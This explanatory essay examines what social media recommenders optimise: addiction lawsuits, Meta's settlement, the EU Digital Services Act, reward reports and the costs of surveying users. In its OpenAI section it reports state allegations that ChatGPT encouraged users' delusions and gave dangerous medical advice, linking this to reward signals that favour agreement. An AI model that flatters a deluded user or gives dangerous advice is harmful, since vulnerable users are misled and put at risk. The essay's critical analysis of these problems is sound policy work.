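Other critics think the cases went too far. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University. Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop using social media even though it seriously damages their lives, but the wrong word for the vast majority. She says psychologists disagree about the diagnosis partly because much of the research relies on self-reports, and because many heavy users show no clinical impairment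 unless they had earlier problems.

This is a good reason to doubt that a typical teenager is ill, but it doesn't support the assumption that time spent shows value. The adults who paid for a tool to limit their own phone use were not ill either. Nesi herself argues that keeping the word for extreme cases would strengthen efforts to hold platforms accountable, because using it loosely shifts attention from the service's design to the user's diagnosis.

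The objection about speech is harder to answer. Techdirt argues that choosing which posts to show is an editorial decision, and that calling it a product defect exposes every website to lawsuits. Keller argues that the US Constitution's protection of free speech bars many of the laws states have proposed, and that settlements let officials get the same results without giving internet users a chance to object. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports similar concerns but also quotes Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, which welcomed having protections on by default. An analysis in Lawfare points out that age checks also threaten anonymous speech, because Meta has to collect information about every user to find the teenagers.

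These worries may help explain why the settlement limits hours instead of changing the ranking. California has tried to change the ranking directly, with a law that restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. In November 2025, Meta asked a federal court to block those restrictions (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025). Nine months later, it accepted a non-personalised feed as an option. This suggests that Meta objects more to losing its ranking as the default than to offering an alternative, though it may also have sincere constitutional objections to the law.

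### European rules and the suits against OpenAI

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some count more than others. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, assess the risks their systems create and take steps to reduce them, which can include changing the recommender. Independent auditors check these companies every year, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

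The duty to explain is limited, because a company can truthfully list "how likely you are to watch" among its criteria without publishing its weight or the results that decide which changes the company launches. The duty to reduce risks could go much further. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. It named the highly personalised recommender alongside infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, and suggested that TikTok might have to adapt the recommender as well as add breaks. TikTok rejected the finding. An order to adapt the recommender would come closer to changing its target than anything in the Meta settlement, but the Commission would still need to say what the adapted recommender should achieve.

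Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". If the states win only on the claim that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, the company could comply by describing ChatGPT differently. To address the causes of the chatbot's behaviour, a court would have to consider which reward signals favour agreeing with a deluded user and which test results lead OpenAI to launch a model.

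### A reward report for a feed

Someone who wants to change a target first needs to know what it is and why the company chose it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standard document for recording this, which the designers would update throughout a system's life. Its six sections cover the system's basic details, what the system optimises and why, whom it affects, how it works, how the designers tested it and how they will maintain it.

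The second section is the most useful for finding unexamined incentives. Designers must state the goal and list the measures in the reward. They must also list any measures outside the reward that they use to tune the system, which would include a rule for launching changes. They then list "oversight metrics", which they watch but do not optimise, and explain why these are not in the reward. Finally, they describe known failures, such as earlier cases of similar systems exploiting their targets.

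A short report for the invented service that had to choose between two videos might contain these entries:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| System details | The ranking team runs the home feed and has used this target since March |
| Goal | More viewing, which brings in advertising revenue |
| Measures in the reward | Predicted minutes watched |
| Other measures used for tuning | A change launches if minutes per user rise and complaints do not |
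| Oversight measure | Share of surveyed viewers who are glad they watched; not in the reward because few people answer |
| Known failures | Misleading titles; long videos that most viewers regret |
| People affected | Viewers, their families, video makers and advertisers |
| Ways to object | A "not interested" button; no appeal for video makers |
| Implementation | One point per predicted minute; the team has not compared minutes with viewers' later opinions |
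| Evaluation | Two-week tests on 5% of users; longer effects unknown |
| Reasons for an early review | Fewer than half of surveyed viewers are glad they watched |
| Changelog | June: the team tested a reward for satisfaction and rejected it because minutes fell by 2% |

Video B, which satisfied only 30% of its viewers, would soon trigger a review if the service showed it widely. The entry on implementation would show that the team had never checked its belief about minutes watched, and the changelog would show that it had given up satisfaction for viewing time. Managers might defend that decision, but they could no longer make it unknowingly. X's published weights include nothing comparable to the changelog, which Gilbert and colleagues consider the key difference between reward reports and other documentation for machine learning.

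"Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning" includes example reports for a film recommender, a game-playing system, traffic control and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. The BlenderBot 3 report was prepared with the chatbot's designers, who were asked, among other things, which outputs would make them take it offline and who could veto its public use. Most companies would dislike answering such questions about their most profitable product.

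A company writing its own report could list its official goal as the goal. Its lawyers would also advise against recording that viewers regret what they watch, since a future plaintiff could show that page to a jury. The reports would therefore be most informative where a regulator required them and an auditor could compare them with the company's records. If the report named satisfaction as the goal, but the company had launched every change that raised minutes watched and lowered satisfaction, the auditor could report the discrepancy. An auditor with the access that Meta has granted could make this comparison, but the settlement would have to require it.

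### What it would cost to ask people

Documentation can reveal a bad target without supplying a better one. Cooper and Arnao recommend making more use of surveys that appear in people's feeds. A platform can use the answers it receives to predict everyone else's, and add the prediction to the ranking score. The choice of question matters a good deal:

| Question | Problem it could reveal | Problem it could miss |
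|---|---|---|
| Are you glad you watched this? | Misleading titles | Attacks on opponents that viewers enjoy |
| Did you stay longer than you meant to? | Feeds that are hard to leave | Unpleasant posts in a short session |
| Did you have a bad experience here this week? | Abuse and unwanted contact | An evening lost to harmless videos |
| How do you feel about people on the other political side? | Growing hostility | Harm unrelated to politics |

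Using the last question would also mean that a company steers its users' political feelings, and many people would object to that even if the aim was to make users friendlier. Cooper and Arnao describe another approach, bridging, which promotes content that people with different views approve of. Platforms have used it to choose notes that add context to posts, but not yet to rank their main feeds.

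According to Cooper and Arnao, platforms rely more on engagement because it produces far more data. Suppose a hypothetical service with 10 million daily users asks 1% of them a question each day, and a tenth of those asked reply. That makes 10,000 answers a day. If a team tests a change by comparing two groups, each with 5% of users, it gets 500 answers a day from each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in satisfaction from 60% to 59%, by the usual statistical standard, the team needs about 38,000 answers from each group, which takes 76 days. It has a record of minutes watched for all 500,000 people in each group from the first day.

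The service could get its answer in about eight days by surveying ten times as many people, but that would mean interrupting a million users a day. Predicted answers are less useful here than in ranking, because the team wants to know how people would answer about a new feed, and a model trained on answers about the old one may get that wrong.

The other cost is the revenue lost when people watch less. Services that sell advertising and show many posts that people regret would lose the most, like the gossip feed that would lose 60% of its advertising space. Some of the money might come back later if satisfied users stay with the service longer, as the platforms' own experts expect. A legal limit on teenagers' time would also make the change cheaper, because a company loses nothing by removing unwanted minutes that the limit already rules out.

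Engineers could add a survey prediction to the score in their existing systems. Managers would have the harder task of refusing to launch a change that raised viewing but lowered satisfaction. A company that did so alone might lose users' time to its rivals, so regulators could require all the large platforms to measure satisfaction in the same way and publish the results, before deciding whether to make anyone optimise it. Cooper and Arnao also suggest requiring platforms to work with ranking software made by other organisations, so that users could choose who writes the target. Those organisations would need funding for their own surveys.
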